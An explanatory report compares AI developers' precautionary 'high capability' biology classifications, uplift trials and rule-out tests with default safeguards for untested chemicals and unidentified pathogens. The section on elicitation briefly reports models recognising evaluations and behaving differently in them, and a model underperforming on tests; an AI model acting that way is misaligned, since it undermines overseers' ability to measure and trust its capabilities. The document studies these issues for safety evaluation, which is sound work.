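# Treating a general AI model as high capability in biology before its evaluations are finished

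## What it means to classify a model before its tests are finished

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and some have begun to take precautions before the results are conclusive. The first prominent cases in biology came in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards meant for a more dangerous class of model, although it had not established that Opus 4 belonged to that class. OpenAI did much the same in July. In a precautionary classification like these, a developer applies the safeguards for a higher capability level while it is still unknown whether the model has reached that level.

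Precautionary classification addresses a problem of timing. A company has a finished model and a launch date, but the quick tests look worrying because the model answers questions about laboratory virology better than most virologists do. It would take months to run the experiments that might settle whether the model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, and nobody has run them yet. If the company waits for the results, it will probably have a stronger model ready by the time they arrive. If it releases the model with ordinary protections, it risks finding out later that the model needed stronger ones. A precautionary classification lets the company release the model with the protections that a bad result would have required.

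### Models, thresholds and uplift

A general AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, can handle many kinds of task, including biology, law and programming. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, distinguish such models from biological foundation models, which learn from protein or gene sequences and can generate new ones. The concern about general models is mostly that a chatbot's explanations, plans and troubleshooting might help users get past the point where a lack of training would have stopped them.

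Researchers call that help uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that people who study human performance also use the word for welcome gains. Uplift is always relative to a baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that as of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. With a fixed year as the baseline, a model's measured uplift does not shrink merely because rival tools have improved, while a moving baseline comes closer to measuring what the model adds today.

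A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies' thresholds for biology are slight variations on the same one, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. OpenAI calls its version High capability, a label from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that a High model could give meaningful assistance to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. Each company's definition depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much help that is. Two experts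 could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

Safeguards are the protections that follow from the classification. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (separate programs that check the conversation and block hazardous content), monitoring accounts, setting rules about who may have fuller access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4. Some safeguards affect ordinary users. For example, OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level explanations of sensitive biology but withhold step-by-step detail, which an honest student may also want.

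### The kinds of test, from cheapest to dearest

A question set, or benchmark, is the cheapest way to examine a model's biology. SecureBio, which builds such tests, estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers specialised laboratory troubleshooting. According to Chan and colleagues, virologists answering within their own fields got 22.1% right, and the leading model at the time got 43.8%. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test. Such a score is good evidence of knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could carry out the model's advice in a laboratory.

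Agent tasks cost more, because the model works alone with software tools on a job of many steps. Edison Scientific ran 13 models on 20 research tasks in ordinary computational biology, with no hazardous content. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks of its own and counts a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, according to the system card released with it. In the same card, Anthropic says it plans to retire another automated test, which grades the model's DNA designs, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

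In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and question the model at length. The Frontier Model Forum considers this back-and-forth the key element, since experts can follow up on an answer in a way that a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But the results depend on individual opinion. Anthropic asks its reviewers to rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists placed it near a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

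Anthropic also paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence for a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists' plans. Every team had the model, so the only evidence of what it added is the participants' opinion. Seven of nine thought the task would have been impossible without it.

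An uplift trial provides the missing comparison by assigning people to work with or without a model and measuring how each group does. Ideally, participants work in a real laboratory on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. SecureBio ranks this as the most convincing evidence short of an actual incident or near-miss, and estimates that a trial with enough participants costs millions of dollars. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory among employees who had never done bench work. It says that such studies "can take months to plan and run".

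Even a long, well-funded trial may not give an answer. SecureBio explains that a trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants, if the task is unsuitable, or if the control group gets AI help anyway through ordinary web services. A sceptic can also reject a positive result because the trial tested complete beginners, when the worry was about people with some training.

All these tests depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Web search, extra training on biological data or better instructions can all raise a score, so a measured result is usually a lower bound on the model's ability. Refusals also make a model look less able than it is. Anthropic therefore runs many of its tests on a version without the usual safety training, but found that even this version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed. The *International AI Safety Report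 2026* (2026) also describes how models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently in them than they would in use.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A rule-out test takes few resources to run. Failing it shows that a model is below a capability threshold, but passing it does not show that the model is above. Passing a rule-in test, which takes more resources, would show that the model has crossed the threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such results, gives an example of a rule-out test. A developer gives the model a multiple-choice troubleshooting test on which a novice with an undergraduate science degree would score 60%. The developer declares beforehand that a score below this level will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. Answering such questions is easier than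 helping with real laboratory work, so a model that cannot answer them can hardly help in the laboratory. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of danger, and the developer has to test further.

Failing a test can change the estimate of a model's danger more than passing it does, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a certain question set 98 times in 100, and a harmless one 60 times in 100. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%. If models in general then get better at biology, until harmless ones pass 95 times in 100, a pass leaves the chance at about 20%.

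In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published in August 2024, Luca Righetti wrote that companies were replacing each test their models passed with a slightly harder one. Righetti expected that models might match experts on all of these tests by 2025 or 2026 while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would persuade nearly everyone. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors, and half would have only the internet. People would still have to agree on what success rate justifies drastic action, and Righetti asked whether 5% would be enough or whether it would take 50%.

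A rule-out test works only if the testers have properly drawn out the model's capabilities, and SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly suspecting a harmless one. Still, rule-out tests worked well enough while models were weak, because the models failed the easy tests and nobody needed the hard ones.

Quick tests stop being reassuring once a model is good at biology in general. A developer may find this out weeks before a planned launch, but the trial that could replace those tests needs recruits, a laboratory and months of work. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage such a trial once a year, but not for every release. Anthropic (2026), in the post introducing the third version of its safety policy, calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly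 that the risk is low, but those tests don't support a strong argument that the risk is high either. The company had already said in 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer near a threshold. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get more evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the work was complete.

The delay makes some results less useful than others. As one reader of SecureBio's article observed, if a trial shows that a model gives novices substantial help, its more capable successors presumably do too. But a trial that finds no effect is little evidence about next year's model. SecureBio hopes to get more from each trial by recording where the model misled participants, then using questions that are cheap to run to check whether newer models make the same mistakes. This would be a large saving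 if it worked, but SecureBio says the link between scores and potential harm is still poorly understood.

### Findings, presumptions and withheld releases

A developer can classify a model as high capability as a precaution, without having found that the model has the capability. In *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for a 2025 product that could browse the web and run programs, OpenAI says that it has "decided to treat this launch as High capability" and that it does "not have definitive evidence" of the ability in question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by contrast, reports a finding about computer security, where the level above High is Critical. It states that the model GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" and describes what the model can do. In another notice, OpenAI described only the state of its evidence, writing that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities.

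A provisional classification can quickly become a finding when others repeat it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic states in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the model meets the company's threshold for help with known weapons. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it has "conservatively treated" its previous models as having that ability, and adds that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. The company also notes that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant protections are in place, so a provisional label can last a long time. Such a label also persuades fewer outsiders than a finding would. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

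A legal presumption based on computing power rests on even less knowledge of the particular model than a precautionary classification, which a developer usually makes after testing the model and finding the results worrying. Lawmakers pick an amount of training computation and attach duties to any model above it, whatever its biology scores. The amount is easy to check, but the Frontier Model Forum calls it an imperfect proxy for risk because more computation does not always mean more danger. European law presumes "systemic risk" in this way, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of models with such risk must assess and mitigate biological risks.

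The classification does not by itself keep a model off the market. Under OpenAI's rules, the company can release a model that reaches High once it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks, which can mean delaying the release, limiting who can use the model or removing some features. But a developer's monitoring and account rules don't cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so classifying such a model as dangerous comes close to deciding not to publish it.

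Environmental law has long used this reasoning, under the name of the precautionary principle. Its best-known form is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible harm to the environment should not put off cost-effective protection merely because the science is still uncertain. The Wingspread Statement, drawn up by scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on those who propose an activity rather than on the public. A developer that keeps the stricter safeguards until it can rule out that its model has reached a capability threshold has taken on much of that burden, though it sells the model in the meantime.

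## Untested chemicals: strict limits set before toxicity is known

Toxicologists had to make decisions without data long before AI developers did. Chemists handle untested substances, and regulators have to decide how much of them people may breathe or eat. Some of the default rules for these cases are bare assumptions, while others are calculated from data on hundreds of tested chemicals.

One of the simplest rules of this kind applies in American laboratories. A chemical reaction often produces by-products, and the chemist may not know what they are. When a by-product's composition is unknown, the laboratory standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, says that "the employer shall assume that the substance is hazardous" (29 CFR 1910.1450, FindLaw text current to January 2025). Washington State law gives employers the same instruction.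 If a laboratory makes a substance only for its own use and knows the composition, the employer must determine whether it is hazardous.

Assuming that an unidentified by-product is hazardous adds little work. A laboratory that uses hazardous chemicals must already have a written chemical hygiene plan, which covers working procedures, fume hoods, training and medical care, and the employer applies that plan to the by-product. The quantities are also small, since OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* defines laboratory scale as work with containers that one person can handle easily and safely. The employer does not have to treat the by-product as the most dangerous substance in the laboratory. The standard has employers consider further measures, such as a designated work area, for carcinogens and other particularly hazardous substances. The assumption ends once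 a chemist identifies the by-product.

### New chemicals awaiting data

A company that wants to sell a new chemical in the United States has more to lose from such a rule. Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, it must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts production, and EPA can extend its review by up to 90 more days. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars the company from starting until EPA has made a determination. EPA may find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it is not likely to, or that the information EPA has is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects.

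That last finding is about the evidence, and it alone requires EPA to issue an order under section 5(e), headed "Regulation pending development of information". EPA must also issue one if the chemical may present an unreasonable risk in the absence of sufficient information, or if companies will make a lot of it and many people will come into contact with it. The order prohibits or limits production, use or disposal as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, and EPA may not consider costs. The company can begin production while it develops the missing information, but "only in compliance with the order". An AI developer imposes a similar arrangement on itself when it releases a model under stricter safeguards while an uplift trial is still running.

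If EPA misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fees, but it still has to make a decision, and the company has to wait for it. Section 5(e) sets no date by which the missing information must arrive, so a restriction can last as long as nobody does the tests. EPA's negotiated orders of the early 1990s did provide a way to end restrictions, by listing the information EPA needed to evaluate the chemical and describing how EPA could modify or revoke the order.

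### Dividing by ten

When toxicologists have some animal data, they set a limit by starting from the no-effect dose, the highest dose at which a study found no harm. They then divide it by uncertainty factors to allow for what they don't know. Suppose the no-effect dose in rats is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Toxicologists divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a limit of 0.1 mg/kg a day. If an important study is missing, they may divide by another 10, which lowers the limit to 0.01 mg/kg a day. The hundredfold margin dates from 1954, according to *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020).

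The last factor of 10, which lowers the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 mg/kg, is a guess about how toxic the missing study might show the chemical to be, made without new evidence. The study may show that the provisional limit is too strict or too lenient. If it finds a no-effect dose of 2 mg/kg, the hundredfold margin gives a limit of 0.02 mg/kg, twice the provisional one. If the no-effect dose is 0.5 mg/kg, the limit should be 0.005 mg/kg, so the provisional limit was too high even with the extra factor.

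In 1996 Congress wrote a factor of this kind into the Food Quality Protection Act, which governs how much pesticide residue EPA may allow on food. For effects that have a harmless dose, the text now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires EPA to add a tenfold margin for infants and children, to allow for "potential pre- and post-natal toxicity and completeness of the data". EPA may use a different margin "only if, on the basis of reliable data, such margin will be safe" for them. The wording is the same in a copy of the U.S. Code's *Tolerances and exemptions for pesticide chemical residues* that its publisher checked for updates in January 2026. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* traces the provisions for children to a National Academy of Sciences report on pesticides in their diets.

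Under this rule, EPA needs evidence to remove the margin but not to keep it. Even so, EPA usually removes it. Naidenko reviewed EPA documents from 2011 to 2019, some still in draft, on 59 pesticides. Among the pesticides that were not organophosphates (a family of insecticides that act on the nervous system), EPA added a children's factor for four of the 31 it had assessed for short-term dietary exposure and five of the 41 it had assessed for long-term dietary exposure. Some of these factors were 3 instead of 10. By contrast, EPA applied the full tenfold factor to 11 of the 12 organophosphates.

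These counts don't show whether EPA was lax, because the Act lets it drop the factor for a pesticide with thorough studies in young animals. EPA mostly kept the factor where it saw a gap, such as a missing study or one in which even the lowest dose did harm. Naidenko, of the campaign organisation Environmental Working Group, considers the low share a missed opportunity to protect children. In 2008, a federal appeals court reviewed seven of EPA's decisions. According to Iowa State University's summary, *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the court found that EPA had reliable data for dropping the tenfold factor in four cases but had failed to explain its data in the other three.

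### Default bands for new drugs

Drug companies face the problem even earlier. Their staff begin handling a new compound before most of the animal studies are complete, according to *Sharks and Swimmers*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists. Companies therefore often start with an exposure band, a range of acceptable concentrations in the air, and revise it as data accumulate. Maier (2011) describes these bands as order-of-magnitude estimates, which companies lower by default safety factors to allow for gaps in the data. *Exposure Banding (Occupational)*, from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, offers five bands, A to E, for chemicals in general that have no exposure limit.

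A band is useful because it specifies what equipment to use. *Control Banding in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Naumann, 2008) describes the drug company Merck's system, which has six categories ranging from ordinary good manufacturing practice to processes that no person touches. Merck puts compounds it knows little or nothing about in category P-3 (P for preliminary). The permitted concentration is 10 to 100 micrograms (µg) per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. A worker breathes about 10 cubic metres in that time and so takes in 100 to 1,000 µg. Category 3 requires ventilated enclosures. The next category up requires tighter containment, such as a glove box, and rules out some equipment that category 3 allows, such as booths with a downward flow of air.

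The default is in the middle of Merck's scale. The company judged that it would protect workers adequately even if a compound later proved to have some health concerns, and reserved the upper categories for compounds with evidence of harm. Merck's staff later checked the default against data on well-studied compounds. They concluded that 100 µg a day was low enough for a compound with no sign of unusual toxicity, and recommended 10 µg for one that limited data suggested was toxic or potent and 1 µg for a possible carcinogen.

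Naumann takes this as support for the default, but it supports only the bottom of the band, because a worker exposed at the top would take in ten times the recommended amount. Naumann answers that average exposures have to stay near the bottom of the band for most individual measurements to fall within it. Merck also had about ten years' experience of setting numerical limits for particular drugs, and designing equipment to meet them, before it felt able to sort unfamiliar compounds into categories.

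### The threshold of toxicological concern

Food regulators can set a limit for a substance with hardly any toxicity data if they know its chemical structure and can estimate how much of it people eat. They use the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake below which harm is unlikely for a whole group of chemicals. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out the version that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires in its own work.

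An assessor sorts the substance by its structure, checking first whether it might damage DNA and then whether it is an organophosphate or a carbamate, a related group. Any other substance goes into one of three structural classes, based on 33 questions that Cramer, Ford and Hall devised in 1978. Class I consists of simple substances that the body breaks down efficiently. Class III contains substances whose structures "permit no strong initial presumption of safety", and Class II is in between. Each category has its own limit. The table shows how the limits apply to an untested substance that people take in at 20 µg a day.

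| Group | Limit, µg per person per day | Intake of 20 µg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of damaging DNA | 0.15 | about 133 times the limit |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 18 | slightly above |
| Structural class III | 90 | below |
| Structural class II | 540 | below |
| Structural class I | 1,800 | below |

If the substance is in class III and nothing suggests that it damages DNA, the assessor can conclude that harm is unlikely. If its structure suggests that it might damage DNA, the same 20 µg is far over the limit. The assessor then cannot clear the substance with the general method and has to examine it individually, though exceeding the limit does not prove that it is harmful. In this respect, the method works like a rule-out test for an AI model.

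The 90 µg figure comes from a database of 613 chemicals with 2,941 no-effect doses. The researchers who compiled it kept the most cautious dose for each chemical, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. If a study was too short to represent lifelong exposure, they divided its result by three. They then took the 5th percentile of the doses for the 448 class III chemicals, which was 0.15 mg/kg a day, so 95% of those chemicals had a higher no-effect dose. Dividing by the usual factor of 100 gives 0.0015 mg/kg, or 1.5 µg/kg, and multiplying by a body weight of 60 kg gives 90 µg a day.

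About 22 of the 448 chemicals therefore had a no-effect dose lower than the one behind the limit. A person exposed to 90 µg a day of one of these would usually still be well below the dose that harmed animals, but with less than the full hundredfold margin. Regulators who accept the limit accept that an untested substance might be as toxic as these. They can estimate roughly how likely that is because so many chemicals of the same class have been tested. Researchers have run only a handful of uplift trials on general AI models, too few to calculate a 5th percentile.

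The 0.15 µg limit comes instead from a database of how strongly various chemicals cause cancer. EFSA excludes some very potent carcinogens from the method, along with steroids, substances that build up in the body, and types of substance missing from the database, such as metals and proteins. It also excluded hydrazines until it found that only 2 of 57 would carry a cancer risk above one in a million at the limit.

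Under this method, many substances also need no testing. Substances with intakes below its limit get low priority, so assessors can spend their time on those with higher intakes or more worrying structures. EFSA's *Threshold of toxicological concern* describes this as prioritising chemicals that need more data over those that assessors can presume to present no appreciable risk. A cautious default can therefore also save work. But More and colleagues rule out the method wherever European food law requires toxicity data, as it does for pesticides and food additives, and wherever enough data exist for a proper assessment.

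### Inference from a tested relative

EFSA's assessors first check whether anyone has tested a close chemical relative of the substance. Inferring an untested substance's toxicity from such a relative is called read-across. Suppose an untested solvent differs from a well-studied one by a single carbon atom, and the body turns both into the same products. A toxicologist might take the tested solvent's no-effect dose of 10 mg/kg, divide it by the usual 100, and divide again to allow for doubt about how similar the two solvents are. An AI developer reasons in much the same way when it infers a new model's ability from its predecessor's results.

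More and colleagues say that assessors should use read-across and other data instead of the general limits when those data are sufficient for a normal assessment. To judge whether a substance damages DNA, they recommend that assessors combine evidence from related chemicals with results from at least two independent computer models, and not base the decision on any single piece of evidence. A narrower provision in the US Toxic Substances Control Act lets EPA exempt a company from certain data requirements if its chemical is equivalent, not just similar, to one for which EPA already has the data.

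Regulators sometimes judge a whole chemical family together, which can tighten or relax a default. In 2015 EPA proposed applying the tenfold children's factor to organophosphates as a group. In 2019 it decided it could drop the factor for pyrethroids, another family of insecticides, for people of all ages.

A chemical's structure can be misleading, however. Organophosphates needed a separate, lower limit because their 5th-percentile no-effect dose was about a tenth of that for other substances that damage nerves. The makers of Toxtree, a free program that works through the 33 questions automatically, found that the original scheme had put several fairly toxic substances in class I or II, so they added five rules in an extended version. Different programs and experts can also put the same substance in different classes, so More and colleagues tell assessors to document how they reached the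 result.

### Objections to the defaults

Critics object that the defaults overstate risk, and for most chemicals they are designed to. Of the class III chemicals in the database, 95% had a higher no-effect dose than the one behind the 90 µg limit. The researchers also chose the most cautious result for each chemical, and divided no-effect doses from short studies by three where EFSA's scientific committee recommends two. Each choice is defensible, but together they make the limit stricter than a typical class III chemical would get from its own data. This matters more for the children's factor, which can reduce the amount of a pesticide that EPA allows on food, than for the threshold of toxicological concern, where a substance that exceeds the limit only gets a closer look.

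Not every default is generous, though. Naidenko cites research suggesting that people can differ in sensitivity by more than the factor of 10 that the limits allow for. More and colleagues report that when several groups recalculated the class limits from other datasets, the results generally agreed with the original limits. The limits therefore don't seem to depend much on which 613 chemicals were in the original database. This agreement doesn't show whether 100 is the right number to divide by, because that number is a convention.

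The other common complaint is that strict rules for new chemicals keep safer ones off the market. The Toxic Substances Control Act lends this some support. A company needs EPA's determination before it makes a new chemical, but not to keep making an old one for an existing use, so a harmful product can stay on sale while its replacement waits. The wait may be 180 days, or longer if EPA misses its deadline. Such delays are therefore possible, but the law's structure doesn't show how often they have happened or how much harm they have caused. EPA can also reduce the delay under Section 5(e) by letting the company produce the chemical under restrictions while testing continues.

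Pesticide law deals with the trade-off more directly for residues for which EPA cannot identify a harmless dose. EPA may leave an existing limit for such a residue in place if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk than the residue poses. Even then, the yearly risk may be at most ten times what the law would normally allow, and the lifetime risk at most twice. After five years, EPA has to check that the justification still holds.

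Lawyers on the industry side expected the pesticide law to be challenging, but thought it could work if EPA relied on good data and gave companies enough time to collect them (Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues, 1998). The group included the general counsel of the American Crop Protection Association. Naidenko credits the Act with restrictions on organophosphates, whose use in the United States fell by 70% between 2000 and 2012. That figure does not separate the effect of the tenfold factor from that of the Act's other provisions, or show whether the products farmers used instead were safer.

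Naidenko complains that EPA gives up the default too easily, and the fungicide tebuconazole is an example. In animal studies it caused malformations of the nervous system, and the researchers found no dose without such effects. EPA's scientists recommended the full tenfold factor for short-term dietary exposure in 1998. In 2008 EPA reduced the factor to three, citing an unpublished analysis, and it kept the lower figure in 2018. The law allows such a change only on reliable data, but outsiders could not easily check whether these data were reliable.

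## Unidentified pathogens and recombinant DNA: high containment first

Microbiologists choose among a few graded sets of laboratory precautions, often before they know what they are handling. They can't just divide a permitted dose by another ten, as toxicologists can when unsure about a chemical, because a germ multiplies and an infected worker may pass it on. A mistake can infect several people. In one community hospital, a laboratory worker accidentally grew *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that can spread through the air, on an open bench, and eight of the laboratory's 26 staff caught it.

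The case appears in the fifth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The manual also cites surveys up to 1978 in which diagnostic laboratories, whose staff routinely handle unidentified germs, accounted for 17% of laboratory infections. A later search covering the next 20 years found 1,267 infections, 45% of them in diagnostic laboratories. The CDC suggests that hospitals may have become better at detecting mild infections, or that some laboratories may have used inadequate containment in the early stages of identifying a culture.

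### Risk groups and containment levels

Germs are classified by risk group and laboratories by containment level. The European Union's *Directive 2000/54/EC* (2000), which protects people who work with biological agents, defines four risk groups. Agents in group 1 are unlikely to cause human disease. Those in group 2 can cause disease but are unlikely to spread to the community. Agents in groups 3 and 4 cause severe disease. There is usually an effective treatment or means of prevention for group 3 but usually none for group 4, whose risk of spread may also be high.

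ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, describes the four containment levels in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). The levels run from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each builds on the one below. BSL-1 is ordinary good practice, with gloves, hand-washing and no food. At BSL-2 the laboratory restricts entry, and staff do anything that might splash or create a mist inside a ventilated safety cabinet. A BSL-3 laboratory has two sets of self-closing doors, and its ventilation draws air inwards to keep germs from drifting out. BSL-4 is for frequently fatal diseases that can spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. Staff there wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves fixed into a closed cabinet, and shower before they leave.

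A pathogen's risk group usually corresponds to its biosafety level (BSL), but the level also depends on the work. For HIV, the CDC recommends BSL-2 for blood specimens and BSL-3 for large volumes of virus. A laboratory that grows only research quantities can use a BSL-2 room if its staff follow BSL-3 practices.

Containment levels exist mainly to prevent accidents, but an AI model's safeguards must also withstand people trying to defeat them. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* similarly distinguishes biosafety, which deals with accidents, from biosecurity, which deals with deliberate misuse, though it adds that many measures serve both. The biological rules are therefore a better guide to classifying something under uncertainty than to predicting how well a given safeguard will work.

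### The rules for doubtful agents

The strictest American rule concerns relatives of the deadliest germs. Under the CDC manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, an agent whose antigens (the molecules that the immune system recognises) closely resemble those of an agent that requires BSL-4 "must be handled at this level until sufficient data are obtained" to confirm or change the level. The sixth edition, published in 2020, keeps the principle. ABSA International lists "related agents with unknown risk of transmission" among the agents that belong at BSL-4. The sixth edition's foreword stresses that the manual is advisory, although its editors recognise that some people use it as a regulation.

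This rule resembles read-across in toxicology, since the presumption comes from a known relative. A completely unknown germ gets less strict containment. When a patient's specimen may contain an unidentified agent, the CDC considers it prudent to assume a BSL-2 hazard unless other information indicates a greater one. That is reasonable for a hospital laboratory, where most specimens contain nothing exotic. For unidentified viruses of the kind that insects and ticks carry, American guidance starts at BSL-3 and moves up to BSL-4 if there is evidence of spread through the air. The starting level therefore depends on what the unknown agent is likely to be, as well as on how little is known about it.

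Under Article 18 of the European Union's directive on workers, an agent that cannot be classified clearly "must be classified in the highest risk group among the alternatives". An agent that might belong in group 2 or group 3 therefore goes into group 3, and nobody has to treat it as group 4 merely because it is new.

The directive has other defaults for cases in which the assessor knows even less:

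- If an employer cannot complete a conclusive assessment, but the planned use might seriously endanger workers' health, the work requires at least containment level 3.
- Member states must put any virus already isolated from humans but not yet assessed in group 2 or higher, unless they have proof that it is unlikely to cause disease.
- Laboratories that handle material which may or may not contain a harmful agent, without intending to grow it, should use at least level 2.

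An agent's absence from the official list does not put it in group 1.

A separate law, the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), covers genetically modified micro-organisms in laboratories and factories. It sorts activities, not organisms, into four classes of risk. If the class is in doubt, the laboratory or factory must apply "the more stringent protective measures" unless the national authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones. It also needs the authority's written consent before starting work in class 3 or 4, which can take 45 days at premises already approved for such work and 90 days elsewhere. It must then review its risk assessment periodically, and immediately if new knowledge suggests the assessment is out of date.

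In each of these systems, whoever wants fewer precautions has to supply the evidence, as EPA does before it can drop the children's factor for a pesticide. The CDC wants experimental data before a laboratory relaxes containment for a weakened strain of a pathogen. UNC's *Biological Safety Manual* allows BSL-2 for some vaccine strains of more dangerous viruses, but only if researchers have firmly established that the strain is weak. According to Michigan State University's summary of the sixth edition, a laboratory has to ask NIH before lowering containment for recombinant poxviruses.

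Classifications also have to be kept current. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, complained that the European list had not been updated for a decade, did not reflect current science and left out emerging agents. The European Union replaced the list in 2019, after reaching a similar conclusion in its own evaluation. Until then, the law left each member state to classify new agents itself.

The CDC notes in its manual that needlessly rigorous safeguards bring expense and burden "with little safety enhancement", and that staff may circumvent them. It still recommends considering extra safeguards when there is too little information to judge the risk.

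### SARS-CoV-2 in early 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) applied these rules to the virus that causes COVID-19 when it issued *Laboratory testing for 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) in suspected human cases* (2020) on 17 January, less than three weeks after China had reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. WHO had hardly any data on the new virus, so it adapted existing documents, including its laboratory guidance for MERS, a deadlier coronavirus disease.

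On 2 February the CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) acknowledged that "we do not fully understand the pathogenic potential and transmission dynamics" of the virus. The CDC advised against growing the virus outside a BSL-3 laboratory but allowed most diagnostic work at BSL-2. Ten days later, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) divided the work similarly and added that experiments on infected animals needed BSL-3 facilities.

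The new rules closely followed those that the CDC had written for the first SARS virus, which caused an outbreak in 2002 and 2003. Several entries on the two lists of tasks permitted at BSL-2 are almost identical. The table compares the older rules with advice from February 2020. That advice is from the CDC, except in the last row, where it is from WHO.

| Work | First SARS virus | SARS-CoV-2, February 2020 |
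|---|---|---|
| Examining inactivated tissue or extracted genetic material | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
| Handling untreated patient specimens | BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices | BSL-2, in a safety cabinet |
| Growing the virus | BSL-3 | BSL-3 |
| Infecting animals | BSL-3 animal facility | BSL-3 animal facility |

Evidence from the first SARS virus supported separating diagnosis from culture. That virus killed about 11% of its known patients. Researchers in Singapore and Taiwan caught it after breaches of laboratory practice, and in 2004 infections that began in a Chinese laboratory spread to close contacts and healthcare workers. But the CDC knew of no infection from the routine processing of diagnostic specimens. WHO also reasoned from a related virus, expecting common disinfectants to work on the new virus because it was genetically similar to the MERS virus.

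The CDC was slightly less strict about untreated specimens for the new virus than for the old one, though it told laboratories to assess whether their own circumstances, such as a high volume of tests, made more precautions necessary. If it had required BSL-3 for every test, only laboratories with BSL-3 facilities could have diagnosed patients in the first weeks of the epidemic. That might have protected some laboratory staff but slowed finding out who was infected.

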